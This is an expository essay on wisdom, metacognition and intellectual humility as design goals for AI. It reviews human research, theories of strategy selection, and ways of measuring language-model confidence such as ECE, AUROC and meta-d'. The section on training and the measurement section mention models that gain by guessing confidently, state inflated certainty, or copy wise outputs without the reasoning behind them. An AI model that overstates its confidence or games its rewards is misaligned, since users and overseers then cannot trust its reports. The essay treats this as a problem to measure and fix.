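# Metacognition and Intellectual Humility as Design Targets for Wise AI

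## Wisdom, metacognition and intellectual humility: the ideas and the proposal

Psychologists use "wisdom" to mean the abilities people bring to problems that analysis alone cannot solve, such as a conflict between two values that share no common scale or a choice whose outcomes nobody can list in advance. Some psychologists and computer scientists now want to build those abilities into artificial intelligence. They think machines most lack metacognition, the monitoring and regulating of one's own thinking. They count intellectual humility, the recognition that one's knowledge is limited and one's beliefs may be wrong, as part of metacognition. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) give the fullest statement of the idea in *Imagining and building wise machines*. Their vocabulary comes from some forty years of research on people.

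### What psychologists mean by wisdom

Philosophers have argued about wisdom for millennia, but few psychologists studied it until the 1980s. An influential early programme, at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, treated it as a kind of expertise. Baltes and Staudinger (2000), in *Wisdom*, define it as expert knowledge about "the fundamental pragmatics of life", meaning how to plan a life, manage it and make sense of it. The Berlin group wanted to study expertise in a domain that, unlike chess, has no fixed rules or clear way to win.

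The Berlin group's test gives people a hard problem in a fictitious person's life and asks them to think aloud. One problem concerns a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. Trained judges score the transcript on a seven-point scale against five criteria. Two of these, rich factual knowledge and rich procedural knowledge (knowing how to go about things), would mark any expert. The group considers the other three specific to wisdom: attention to a person's circumstances and stage of life, tolerance for differences in values, and the ability to recognise and manage uncertainty. A response counts as wise only if it scores high on all five criteria, for instance above 5.

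Few groups come close. Clinical psychologists, who work on other people's life problems every day, averaged 3.8. Average scores also stayed flat from about age 25 to 75. To check whether the judges were simply rewarding agreement with the Berlin group's own theory, the researchers tested 21 public figures whom a panel of non-psychologists had nominated as wise. These people scored at least as well as the clinicians.

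The finding that matters most for machines is that, at least among people, intelligence and wise answers do not always go together. In a study with 33 measures of intelligence, personality and thinking style, the ten useful ones together predicted 40% of the variation in wisdom scores. Intelligence accounted for only 2% beyond what it shared with the other measures, while thinking style and creativity accounted for 15%. Intelligence still matters through the shared part. Scores also rose by nearly a full standard deviation when people discussed the problem with someone close to them, or imagined doing so, and then had time to think it over.

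Robert Sternberg, a psychologist known for his work on intelligence, focuses more on what good judgement is for. In his *Balance Theory of Wisdom*, a wise person uses intelligence, creativity, common sense and knowledge, guided by positive ethical values, to reach a common good. They balance their own interests against other people's and those of a community or country, in both the short and the long term, and choose between adapting to their surroundings, changing them and finding new ones. The weights need not be equal; they depend on how much each option contributes to the common good. Sternberg admits that nobody agrees on what the common good is, and he makes finding it, and persuading others of it, a large part of wisdom. In *Wisdom*, Sternberg and Glück distinguish wisdom from intelligence by describing wise people as smart people who use their strengths for a common good.

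By the late 2010s the field had several more models but no common language. Wisdom researchers met in Toronto in July 2019 to address this, guided by a survey of their colleagues. Grossmann, Weststrate, Ardelt and colleagues presented the resulting common wisdom model in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020). They concluded that empirical approaches converge on the "morally-grounded application of metacognition to reasoning and problem-solving". A follow-up article, *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom*, divides the model into two components, moral aspirations and perspectival metacognition. Perspectival metacognition is the part of metacognition that coordinates several viewpoints, including one's own, on problems with no agreed measure of success. Checking a sum for mistakes is also metacognition, but it isn't perspectival because the sum has a right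 answer.

Researchers agree less than the word "consensus" suggests. Sternberg and Grossmann's group still disagree about the place of morality in wisdom. The entry on wisdom in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists further disputes, including whether empathy is part of wisdom, whether questionnaires measure anything more than the wish to look good, and whether wisdom is a property of a person or arises from the interaction between a person and a situation. Smith, Dorfman and colleagues, in *Wisdom Reconsidered*, point out that theories of wisdom often assume a single trait behind its various features, and that this assumption has had little testing. This matters for engineers because if the features do not occur together in people, there is less reason to expect that training a machine in one will produce the others.

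### Metacognition

Proust (2025), in *Metacognition*, describes metacognition as a broad set of skills for planning one's mental efforts, spotting errors, revising strategies, and accepting or rejecting one's own conclusions. Research on it began with memory. In 1965 the psychologist Josef Hart showed that when people cannot recall something, whether they feel they know it is a fairly reliable guide to whether they do.

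*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) sets out the standard framework for metacognition. It divides thinking into an object level, which carries out a task, and a meta level, which maintains a model of how the task is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control is the flow back, by which the meta level starts, continues or stops activity at the object level.

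A student learning French vocabulary for an exam is monitoring her learning when she looks at a word, covers the translation and judges whether she will still know it on the day. She then exercises control by deciding what to do next. If her judgement falls below the standard she has set herself, she goes over the word again or tries another method, such as a rhyme. If it meets the standard, she moves on.

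Either half can fail while the other works. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" system that has information about the object level and no power over it, like a time traveller whom the rules forbid to affect history. Control can also run on a bad reading. In one of their experiments, college students had to keep studying each item until they were sure they would get everything right on the test. They then recalled 49%. The students stopped when they felt sure, exactly as instructed, but the feeling was wrong. (The experiment gave them a single study session per item, and Nelson and Narens leave open whether repeated sessions would help.)

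None of this requires words. Proust cites a study in which 20-month-olds turned to a caregiver for help specifically when they could not remember where a toy was, well before children talk about their own minds. Psychologists disagree over how to interpret such results. Some hold that real metacognition requires explicit beliefs about one's own thinking, while others, including Proust, think feelings of ease, error or uncertainty are enough. The dispute matters for language models because, unlike toddlers, they comment fluently on their own reasoning, but separate evidence is needed to show that the commentary reflects or regulates anything.

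### Intellectual humility and calibration

According to Leary (2018), most definitions of intellectual humility converge on recognising that one's beliefs and opinions might be incorrect. Wisdom researchers define it in terms of knowledge. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, for example, defines it as recognising the limits of what one knows and treats it as a core facet of wisdom. Here, the term also includes acting on that recognition. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about the patient's history than she does.

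Philosophers agree less about what underlies humility. *Too humble for words*, a philosophical article on whether there can be too much humility, finds "nothing like a consensus" among them. On one account, humble people match their attitudes towards their beliefs to the evidence. On another, which the article calls perhaps the most influential, they "own" their limitations, which means keeping them in mind and accepting them and their bad results. Other philosophers have proposed that humility is low concern for status, underestimating one's abilities, or respect for other people as thinkers.

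The account based on evidence is the easiest to quantify, through calibration, which is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. The students who felt sure of everything and recalled half of it were badly calibrated. Someone can be well calibrated without knowing much. A person who knows nothing about horses and gives each of ten runners a 10% chance will be perfectly calibrated over a season of races, but those forecasts won't help anyone choose a horse to bet on.

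Engineers already have tools for measuring how well a model's confidence fits the evidence. Those tools can measure intellectual humility if it mostly consists of that fit, but if it is closer to owning one's limitations or respecting other people's minds, a model could score very well and still lack most of it.

### How a language model is trained

The proposal is mainly about language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, using an algorithm that adjusts the weights at each point so that the word that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. To write an answer, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text so far, and repeats until the answer is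 complete.

A model at this stage is good at continuing text but much less dependable at answering questions, so developers train it further with rewards. In one method, people choose which of two answers they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices, and its predictions become the reward. In another, a program checks whether a mathematics answer is correct or whether code passes its tests, and rewards success. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, get much of their skill from rewards for correct answers.

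These rewards do not automatically favour a model that recognises its limits. A person comparing two answers may prefer the more confident one. A checker that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else treats "I don't know" the same as a wrong guess, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Johnson and colleagues worry more generally that training usually scores what a model produces and ignores how it got there. A model could learn to copy a wise person's decisions without any of the reasoning that makes them wise.

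### Earlier work on machine wisdom

Interest in the subject predates the 2026 article. When the University of Waterloo announced the common wisdom model during the COVID-19 pandemic, it listed artificial intelligence among the fields that could use the model.

The philosophers Karlan and Allen (2022), in *Engineered wisdom for learning machines*, begin with a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software never recognised the woman crossing the road with her bicycle as a pedestrian, and the employee who was supposed to supervise it had mostly been looking at her phone. Karlan and Allen argue that practical wisdom is the right goal for such pairings of human and machine. By this they mean breadth of knowledge and skill, together with the metacognitive awareness needed to plan around one's own limits and those of the environment. They ask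 engineers to put as much wise design into the machine as possible, but most of the wisdom they want to cultivate belongs to the people who design, deploy and use it. They decline to say how much morality practical wisdom must include.

In 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, which drew 90 entries. *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* summarises the winning essays and includes the judges' comments. Rudolf Laine, who took the top prize, argued that much of wisdom is stored-up optimisation, in which people apply the results of past experience, often other people's, instead of searching for a solution on the spot. David Manley, a philosopher on the panel, objected that following inherited practice is only sometimes wise. He argued that a wise person knows why the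 practice deserves trust in the case at hand, and sometimes drops it. Thane Ruthenis, who came second, defined wisdom as higher-level rules of thumb that work on lower-level ones. The judges found this thought-provoking but under-argued, and advised readers to approach it critically. His definition is nonetheless very close to the structure that Johnson and colleagues use.

### The proposal

The 2026 article has eleven authors, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and Igor Grossmann, who led the work on the common wisdom model. They start from the view that AI has become smarter but not correspondingly wiser. Samuel Johnson, the first author, illustrates this in the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems* by saying that if the smartest person in the world were a toddler, nobody would hand over the nuclear codes.

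Johnson and colleagues argue that many real problems are intractable, meaning that optimisation cannot settle them. People cope by using object-level strategies, such as rules of thumb, causal stories and formal calculations. These strategies often give conflicting answers, and any of them can fail when circumstances change. People therefore also need a way to gather missing information, choose between strategies and check that the outcome makes sense. Perspectival metacognition does much of this, through intellectual humility and five related strategies. Johnson and colleagues believe that current AI is weakest in this kind of metacognition, and that improving it would make systems more robust, easier to explain, more cooperative and safer.

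Johnson and colleagues made their claim more specific between their May 2025 preprint and the published version. In the preprint, they already granted that the best models have rudimentary forms of metacognition, and said the models fail at more complex kinds. The published version adds experiments in which models monitored some of their own internal activity or, on easier problems, judged whether a step of reasoning had gone the right way. It also identifies perspectival metacognition as the weakness, and still criticizes more basic failures such as inventing an answer instead of admitting ignorance. The target is now clearer, but it is hard to test because perspectival problems have no answer key.

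It is also an opinion article. Johnson and colleagues report no experiment of their own, and they openly argue by analogy that because wisdom helps people with these difficulties, something like it should help machines. The analogy is weak for the moral half of the 2020 model. Johnson and colleagues accept that most theories of wisdom include concern for others, but they concentrate on metacognition. They note that people who reason wisely tend to care more about the common good, and suggest that wise AI might do so too. One explanation they offer is that serving the common good is often the best policy even for selfish people, if they deal with the same partners repeatedly or have a reputation to protect. Most people meet those conditions, but whether an AI system does depends on how its developers and users deploy it.

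## Rules of thumb and the control that chooses among them

Nelson and Narens distinguished two levels of cognition in the study of memory. Johnson and colleagues apply them to intractable problems such as family quarrels, medical decisions and election campaigns. Object-level strategies produce possible answers, and metacognition manages those strategies.

### The two levels

Many object-level strategies are heuristics, rules of thumb that use a few pieces of information and skip the full analysis. A mother whose children are fighting over money might follow the rule "put family relationships first". Another strategy is narrative thinking, in which someone builds a causal story from experience and analogy to work out what might happen. A political consultant does this when he imagines that his candidate has lost and looks for what went wrong. Other strategies are formal procedures, such as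 the scoring systems that doctors use to estimate a patient's risk.

Heuristics sometimes predict new cases better than methods that use more information. A method that weighs ten facts has to estimate ten weights from past cases. If there are few cases, the weights will partly fit chance patterns in them, which statisticians call overfitting. A rule that uses only the most relevant fact is less prone to overfitting.

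Even good methods need information, so the consultant has to check that he has the facts for his scenarios and fill any gaps, which Johnson and colleagues call input seeking. Methods also conflict, as the proverbs "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" do, and someone has to decide which one fits the current problem (conflict resolution). A method that has worked for years can also fail when conditions change. The mother's usual advice to compromise would be bad if one child were taking advantage of the other, so she needs to check that the result is plausible before she acts on it (outcome monitoring).

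For these jobs people draw on six strategies, which together make up perspectival metacognition:

- Intellectual humility is awareness of what one does and does not know.
- Scenario flexibility means considering the different ways a situation could unfold.
- Context adaptability means identifying what makes a situation like or unlike others.
- Epistemic deference is willingness to defer to someone else's expertise.
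- Perspective seeking means drawing on several points of view.
- Viewpoint balancing means recognising that people's interests differ and integrating them.

Perspective seeking is especially useful for finding inputs and context adaptability for settling conflicts, but the strategies do not match the jobs one to one. Humility on this list covers only awareness, and the other five strategies are ways of acting on it.

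The cardiologist, whom Johnson and colleagues call Daphne, shows how the parts can work in sequence. She starts with her own clinical judgement and a risk score. The patient's symptoms make no sense to her, and she recognises that her usual methods do not fit the case (intellectual humility). She calls the junior colleague who knows the patient's history (perspective seeking), and his opinion gives her another possible answer. "Trust your judgement" and "trust knowledgeable experts" now conflict, so she considers whether something unusual about this patient makes her colleague's expertise less relevant (context adaptability). She decides that it does not, and adopts his view (epistemic deference).

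The published example ends there, but the other two strategies would fit easily. Daphne could ask how the illness might develop if her colleague were wrong, and weigh the patient's dread of surgery against the family's wish to try everything.

Every step is necessary. If Daphne noticed her ignorance but carried on regardless, her monitoring would be accurate but wouldn't help. If she never asked whether her colleague's expertise applied, she would just be doing what he said. The example leaves open how puzzled she should be before she picks up the phone, and how long she should keep consulting people while the patient waits. Computer scientists have a formal way to answer such questions.

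### Putting a price on thinking

In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published a theory of rational metareasoning, which concerns the best use of limited thinking time. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, turned it into a theory of how people choose between strategies. They value a strategy at the payoff one can expect from acting on its answer, minus the cost of the thinking:

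VOC(s, p) = E[U(s, p)] − λ × E[T(s, p)]

VOC stands for the value of computation, s for the strategy and p for the problem. E[U] is the expected payoff, E[T] is the expected thinking time, and λ (lambda) is the payoff a unit of that time would have produced if spent elsewhere. The rational choice is the strategy with the highest VOC.

Suppose a rule of thumb earns 70 points on average and takes one minute, a full analysis earns 78 and takes twelve minutes, and a minute is worth one point. After subtracting the value of the time, the rule of thumb scores 70 − 1 = 69 and the analysis scores 78 − 12 = 66, so the rule of thumb is the better choice. If the points earned triple while the thinking takes as long as before, the rule of thumb scores 210 − 1 = 209 and the analysis scores 234 − 12 = 222, so the analysis is better. The analysis is also better at the original point values if a minute is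 worth less than about 0.73 points.

A computer may well have less need to save time than a doctor does. Johnson and colleagues note that human metacognition serves largely to save scarce mental effort, so an AI with more computing power might rationally think much harder before it acts. Its wisdom could then look rather different from ours. They also point out that computing costs money, which is a reason for an AI to think less.

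The formula also changes the argument about whether heuristics make people irrational. Lieder and Griffiths think the rationality of most heuristics depends on how well they fit the problem, and therefore on whether people choose them at the right time.

### Who chooses how to choose?

In the example above, the better method wins by three points. Someone who spent four minutes working out the two scores would end up with 65, less than either method would have earned if picked blindly. The estimate also needs a method, and somebody has to choose that method too, presumably by using another. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, raises this regress against the cost–benefit theories of strategy selection that psychologists had been proposing since the 1970s. The time the estimate takes is probably the more damaging part of the objection. As Lieder and Griffiths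 concede, a complete cost–benefit analysis would usually take much longer than running the most accurate strategy.

One response is to do without a supervisor. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes the mind as an adaptive toolbox, a stock of simple heuristics that each suit certain environments. With one of these, Take The Best, a person guessing which of two companies' shares will do better looks at the most reliable clue and picks the company it favours. If that clue does not separate the two, the person tries the next most reliable, continuing until one does. Rieskamp reports that Gigerenzer and his colleague Goldstein showed in computer simulations that this rule does as well as more complex strategies, and sometimes better, including one that adds up all the clues weighted by their reliability. On this view, much sound judgement comes from using a simple rule in the right environment.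 Circumstances also narrow the choice of rule, since someone who can recall only one clue cannot use a rule that needs six.

*SSL* (Rieskamp and Otto, 2006) explains the remaining choices by reinforcement. In this theory, strategy selection learning, each strategy has a running total that reflects how well it has worked. The probability that a person uses a strategy is its total divided by the sum of all the totals. Each reward a strategy produces is added to its total, which makes the strategy more likely to be used next time. The person never weighs the strategies' benefits against their drawbacks, so no regress can start.

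Rieskamp tested the idea on an experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks, in which 24 people repeatedly guessed which of two shares would be more profitable. They could buy up to six clues at a penny each, and a correct guess earned seven pence. Buying every clue left a profit of one penny at best, whereas guessing at random earned 3.5 pence on average. Anyone who weighed costs against benefits should have bought very few clues, even in the first round.

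Most people did not start that way. Rieskamp's estimates give an average initial preference of 0.59 for weighing all the clues and 0.41 for Take The Best. With feedback people became more frugal, and by the end 11 of the 24 were most likely using Take The Best, while 9 still weighed the evidence. The theory also gives an idea of the speed. At the average estimates, the two strategies start with totals of about 74 and 52 pence. Four successful uses of Take The Best, at seven pence each, bring it to 80, and from then on it is the likelier choice. (Rieskamp is careful to add that nobody can observe a strategy directly. To say that someone "selected" Take The Best means that it fits their choices well.)

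Strategy selection learning would be simple to implement in a machine. Developers already reward language models for correct answers, and a model trained that way should come to favour the methods that tend to produce them. It would need no separate part to represent and compare its methods. If strategy selection learning were a complete explanation of how methods are chosen, much of the control level in Johnson and colleagues' account would be unnecessary.

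Lieder and Griffiths designed an experiment to show where it fails. They taught 100 people two ways to sort a list of numbers. Cocktail sort is quick for lists that are short or nearly in order, but extremely slow for long lists in nearly reverse order. Merge sort takes about the same time whatever the list's starting order. Participants practised on 11 lists, most of which suited cocktail sort. Then they chose a method for each of 18 new lists, knowing they would have to carry out one of their choices.

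People chose merge sort for 82% of the long, nearly reversed lists, where it was faster, and for under 30% of the others. Of the participants, 83% chose merge sort more often where it was better than where it was worse. A learner that tracks only average success would pick cocktail sort every time, because it did better during practice. Simulations of Rieskamp and Otto's theory could not reproduce participants' pattern of choices. Simulations of a theory that ties strategies to types of problem reproduced it in 59% of runs, but only after the researchers added categories made for this experiment.

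Lieder and Griffiths' own model did so in 70.5% of runs, and its design is their answer to the regress. The model predicts each strategy's payoff and running time from visible features of the problem, such as the length of the list and how nearly sorted it is, rather than working out the full cost–benefit analysis. Each prediction is a weighted sum, and the model adjusts the weights after each use of a strategy, based on the result. It also occasionally tries strategies with an uncertain record, to avoid getting stuck on an early favourite. Most of the computation happens during learning, and a small neural network could do the arithmetic for a new problem in a fraction of a second. The regress therefore ends at a mechanism shaped by experience, which nobody has to choose.

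The same approach has worked for computers. In *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection*, Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues (2014) used it to pick sorting algorithms and outperformed existing methods. Griffiths, Lieder and others accept that choosing computations optimally is itself intractable, and offer an algorithm that learns an approximation. Learning in advance may still not be enough when a task allows a huge number of strategies and evaluating each one takes a lot of computation. In *Strategy selection in complex tasks through adaptive integration*, Mills, Gershman and Tenenbaum address such tasks by combining learned habits of selection with some reasoning during the task.

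This reply concedes more than it may seem to. Lieder and Griffiths' selector also learns from payoffs, and they describe it as structurally similar to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The main difference is that it first takes in features of the problem. When they removed parts of the model to see which ones mattered, these features proved essential both in the sorting task and in a simulation of people choosing between gambles. Choosing by payoff minus a penalty for thinking was essential for sorting but not for the gambles. A machine therefore might not need an elaborate supervisor, but it does need some description of the problem that shows when its usual method is about to fail.

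All these theories need a payoff, which limits what they can explain about wisdom. The first obstacle Rieskamp lists for any cost–benefit theory is that money, accuracy, effort and time have to be put on one scale. This is easy when the outcomes are sorting times or pence. The mother with the quarrelling children has no such scale, and she will never find out how the family would have fared if she had given different advice, so she has no total to update or prediction to correct. Johnson and colleagues mean their six strategies for cases like hers, but they give no rule for how much of each to use or when to stop. The formal theory is precise about problems that call for little wisdom, and nobody has yet extended it convincingly to the rest.

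### Knowledge as an alternative to control

The Berlin group would raise a different objection. They model wisdom as expertise, and experts do well mostly because they know a great deal. To decide well, Daphne has to know which symptoms are odd for this condition, how far to trust a junior doctor's notes, and that this particular colleague has followed the patient for some time. Without those facts, even if she were generally humble and inclined to ask around, she would have asked the wrong person or nobody. Perhaps what looks like skilled control is mainly extensive knowledge about people and situations, including which methods work where.

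The sorting experiment gives this view some support. Participants chose well because they had seen how each method behaved on different lists, and the model's selector is little more than a record of that behavior. But the Berlin researchers never claimed that knowledge was enough, and Johnson and colleagues classify as metacognitive the three Berlin criteria that go beyond knowledge.

For AI, the disagreement is about what developers should work on. Language models are trained on more text about human life than any clinician has read, so on the Berlin account they should already do well on factual knowledge but may lack knowledge of the user's circumstances. A developer who accepted this account would give the model better access to case histories and train it to request them. Johnson and colleagues expect larger gains from better control. Both approaches include input seeking, since a model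 that can identify a missing fact can request it.

### Where the control comes from

Johnson and colleagues suspect that metacognition is mainly a biological adaptation, because people need it in every context, and that people must mostly learn heuristics, because these vary so much with circumstances. They offer this as a starting point and grant exceptions on both sides. They infer that a machine might pick up good heuristics from experience and from other agents, but that experience alone is unlikely to give it metacognition, so developers may have to change its architecture too.

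In *Knowing Ourselves Together*, Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020) argue that people learn explicit metacognition from one another. This kind of metacognition is conscious, fairly slow and usually reportable. For example, skilled typists show automatic metacognition when they slow down very slightly on the keystroke after a mistake, and explicit metacognition when they can report the mistake. Heyes and colleagues accept that infants may inherit a core capacity for the automatic kind, and that other animals also have forms of metacognition.

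They divide what a child has to learn into three abilities. The child must learn to tell feelings apart, so as not to mistake fear of a bear for doubt about whether there was a bear. Adults find this hard too. In one experiment, flashing a disgusted face at people slightly changed their confidence in an unrelated visual task. The child must also learn what a feeling of ease or difficulty means. People usually judge a statement more likely to be true if it is easy to process, but when experimenters made the false statements easy and the true ones hard, participants began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Finally, people have to agree on how to express confidence, such as whether "sure" means right 85% of the time or 75%.

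The best evidence comes from teaching. Training schoolchildren to set goals, question themselves and interpret difficulty improves their reading and mathematics. In a study by Carpenter and colleagues, people who received feedback on their confidence in a visual task became better calibrated in a memory task as well. In another study, which randomly assigned people to meditation training or nutrition advice, the meditators became better at telling their correct memories from their mistaken ones.

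This evidence doesn't settle where the capacity came from, because training can also improve abilities that culture didn't create, as coaching does for running. Heyes and colleagues think there is good evidence that people acquire explicit metacognition by learning from others. They see less evidence for the stronger claim that it became as useful as it is through cultural selection, in which better techniques spread because more people copy them. When they wrote, twin studies had found a genetic component in how confident people are in general, but nobody had used twins to study how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They also predicted that people who are good at judging when they are right would be better at teaching that skill, and proposed experiments to test this.

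Comparisons between countries offer limited evidence that culture shapes metacognition. *Isolating cultural contributions to metacognition* reports that students in Beijing judged their own performance on a perceptual task better than students in London did, with the groups matched for income and general intelligence. The difference appeared mainly in how they processed a decision after getting it wrong. This fits cultural learning, although a difference between two cities could have other causes. *Metacognitive Effort Regulation across Cultures* found that Chinese undergraduates spent longer on problems and solved more of them than Israeli undergraduates and a Western sample, but used their time less efficiently. The Western sample came from the general public, which makes the result harder to interpret. *Conversation and the evolution of metacognition* argues that these abilities probably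 spread through genes and cultural learning together.

Johnson and colleagues' examples make a clean split look doubtful. They list deference to elders among the heuristics that cultures pass down, but epistemic deference among the metacognitive strategies that they take to be mainly evolved. Societies teach their members whom to defer to and when, and probably also whose interests count when balancing viewpoints. Heyes and colleagues deal mostly with confidence in perception and memory, where a biological explanation should be strongest, and even there they find a lot of learning. The more social strategies probably involve at least as much.

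If Heyes and colleagues are right, the outlook for language models is better than the evolutionary view suggests. Human writing is full of the lessons that parents and teachers pass on, including the warning to children that a seemingly obvious answer in a comprehension test may be a trap. But a child who learns to say "I'm not sure" already has a feeling of doubt to attach the words to, whereas a language model first learns the words from text about other people's doubts. To use them properly, it needs some internal signal that tracks its own errors and feedback that ties the words to that signal. Conway-Smith (2026), in *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, thinks engineers will have to build metacognition into machines explicitly, although he regards it in people as an innate capacity that improves with practice.

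How humans acquired metacognition does not by itself settle how hard it is to build into AI. Evolution had to fit metacognition into a brain that grows from a genome, while a developer can adjust any weight in a network using whatever feedback is available. Training might fairly easily produce a capacity that took natural selection millions of years. But a system that has never been corrected about its own confidence might not learn a capacity that children pick up in the playground.

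## Measuring whether a model knows what it knows

If a language model has an internal signal that tracks its errors, its confidence should be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers test this by collecting a confidence score for each answer and comparing it with whether the answer was graded correct. Both steps are error-prone, and some published results reflect the measurement method more than the model's ability to track its errors.

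### Getting a confidence from a model

The simplest way is to ask the model how confident it is in its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) did this in a separate request after the model had answered. The request asked for a whole number from 0, defined as almost no chance of being right, to 100, defined as total certainty, and told the model to output nothing else.

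Researchers can also look at token probabilities, which are the probabilities a model assigns to the next word or piece of a word. On a multiple-choice question, they can read off the probability of the letter the model chose. For longer answers, they can average the log probabilities of all the tokens, but this average partly measures fluency, so a smoothly worded mistake can score highly. Token probabilities also work badly when a model reasons before it answers. As Michael, BenShushan and colleagues point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), once the reasoning contains "the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to follow.

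Another option is to run the same prompt several times and count how often each answer appears. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) calls this consistency sampling. If seven runs out of ten give the same answer, the confidence in that answer is 70%. This needs no access to the model's probabilities, but it takes ten runs instead of one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

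*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) treats the confidence number a model states as the true test of its metacognition, because with the other methods an outside observer infers the uncertainty. But stated numbers also have problems. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 on about 3,100 questions covering general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of the questions, and was right on only 79% of those.

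Dai and Wang then changed the scale. When it ran from 60 to 100, the models' numbers bunched near the top. On a scale from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, gave numbers clearly outside the range 21% of the time. Dai and Wang suspect that the models' answers partly reflect how common each number is in the training text. The form of the question matters too. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when the researchers asked for words, and in 80% when they asked for a number.

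### Calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC

The usual score for calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σ [n(b) / N] × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf(b) is the model's average confidence in them. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

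The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared gap between the confidence c and the outcome o, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (c − o)²

Lower is better here too.

Neither formula directly measures metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. For that, researchers mostly use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph, but the number has a simple meaning. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

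AUROC = P(c for right > c for wrong) + ½ × P(c for right = c for wrong)

A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 questions right. Model A gives 70% confidence on every question. Model B gives 90% confidence on 70 questions, of which it gets 63 right, and 23.3% on the other 30, of which it gets 7 right. Both have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, because the confidence in every bin equals the share of correct answers.

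Their AUROCs are very different. Model A's confidence is always the same, so every comparison is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5. Model B has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which makes 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 63 × 23 = 1,449 of them, and 602 are ties, which count as half. Model B's AUROC is therefore (1,449 + 301) / 2,100, or about 0.83. Someone using Model B could accept the answers marked 90% and check the rest, while Model A's user couldn't tell from its confidence which answers to check first.

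Model B also has the better Brier score, at 0.117 against 0.21 for Model A (lower is better). The score is a baseline that depends only on accuracy, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for separating right answers from wrong ones. At 70% accuracy, the baseline is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Model A's penalty and credit are both zero, so its score equals the baseline. Model B's credit of 0.093 lowers its score to 0.117.

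Because of that baseline, a model can get a low Brier score by knowing the subject well. A model that is right 95% of the time and always gives 95% confidence scores 0.0475, much better than Model B, though its confidence is as useless as Model A's for finding mistakes. AUROC depends only on how confidences are ranked, so it can miss poor calibration. If Model B halved all its confidences, its AUROC would still be 0.83, but its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.35.

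This may explain why studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probabilities are better. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that on 2,487 exam questions, models typically stated a confidence between 90 and 100 whether or not they were right, while high token probabilities were significantly more common on right answers. Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities in the three models where they could compare the two. Both results can hold because the medical study tested how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, while Michael and colleagues tested how closely it matched overall accuracy.

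### Allowing for skill: meta-d′ and the M-ratio

AUROC also depends on how good the model is at the task. A model with strong evidence for most of its answers has more to base its confidence on, so it will tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better even if it monitors itself no more carefully. Psychologists who study perception use signal detection theory to allow for this.

Take a test in which a model labels statements as true or false. It correctly calls 84% of the true statements true (the hit rate, H), and wrongly calls 16% of the false ones true (the false-alarm rate, F). The theory assumes that each statement produces some amount of evidence for being true, that the amounts follow one bell curve for true statements and another for false ones, and that the model answers "true" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Skill is the distance between the centres of the two curves,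 measured in standard deviations and written d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Here z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1, so d′ is about 2. A model with a lower threshold would answer "true" more often, which would raise both rates but leave d′ unchanged.

Now imagine an ideal observer that bases its confidence on all the evidence behind its answer. Given its d′ and its threshold, the theory predicts how well that confidence will separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers run the calculation backwards. They take the model's actual confidences and find the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce them, which they call meta-d′. Dividing by the real d′ gives a measure of metacognitive efficiency, or sensitivity relative to skill:

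M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If meta-d′ is 1.5 in this example, the M-ratio is 0.75, which means the model's confidence reflects only some of the evidence that went into its answers. A ratio above 1 means the confidence reflects information that the answer did not, as when a person notices a mistake just after making it.

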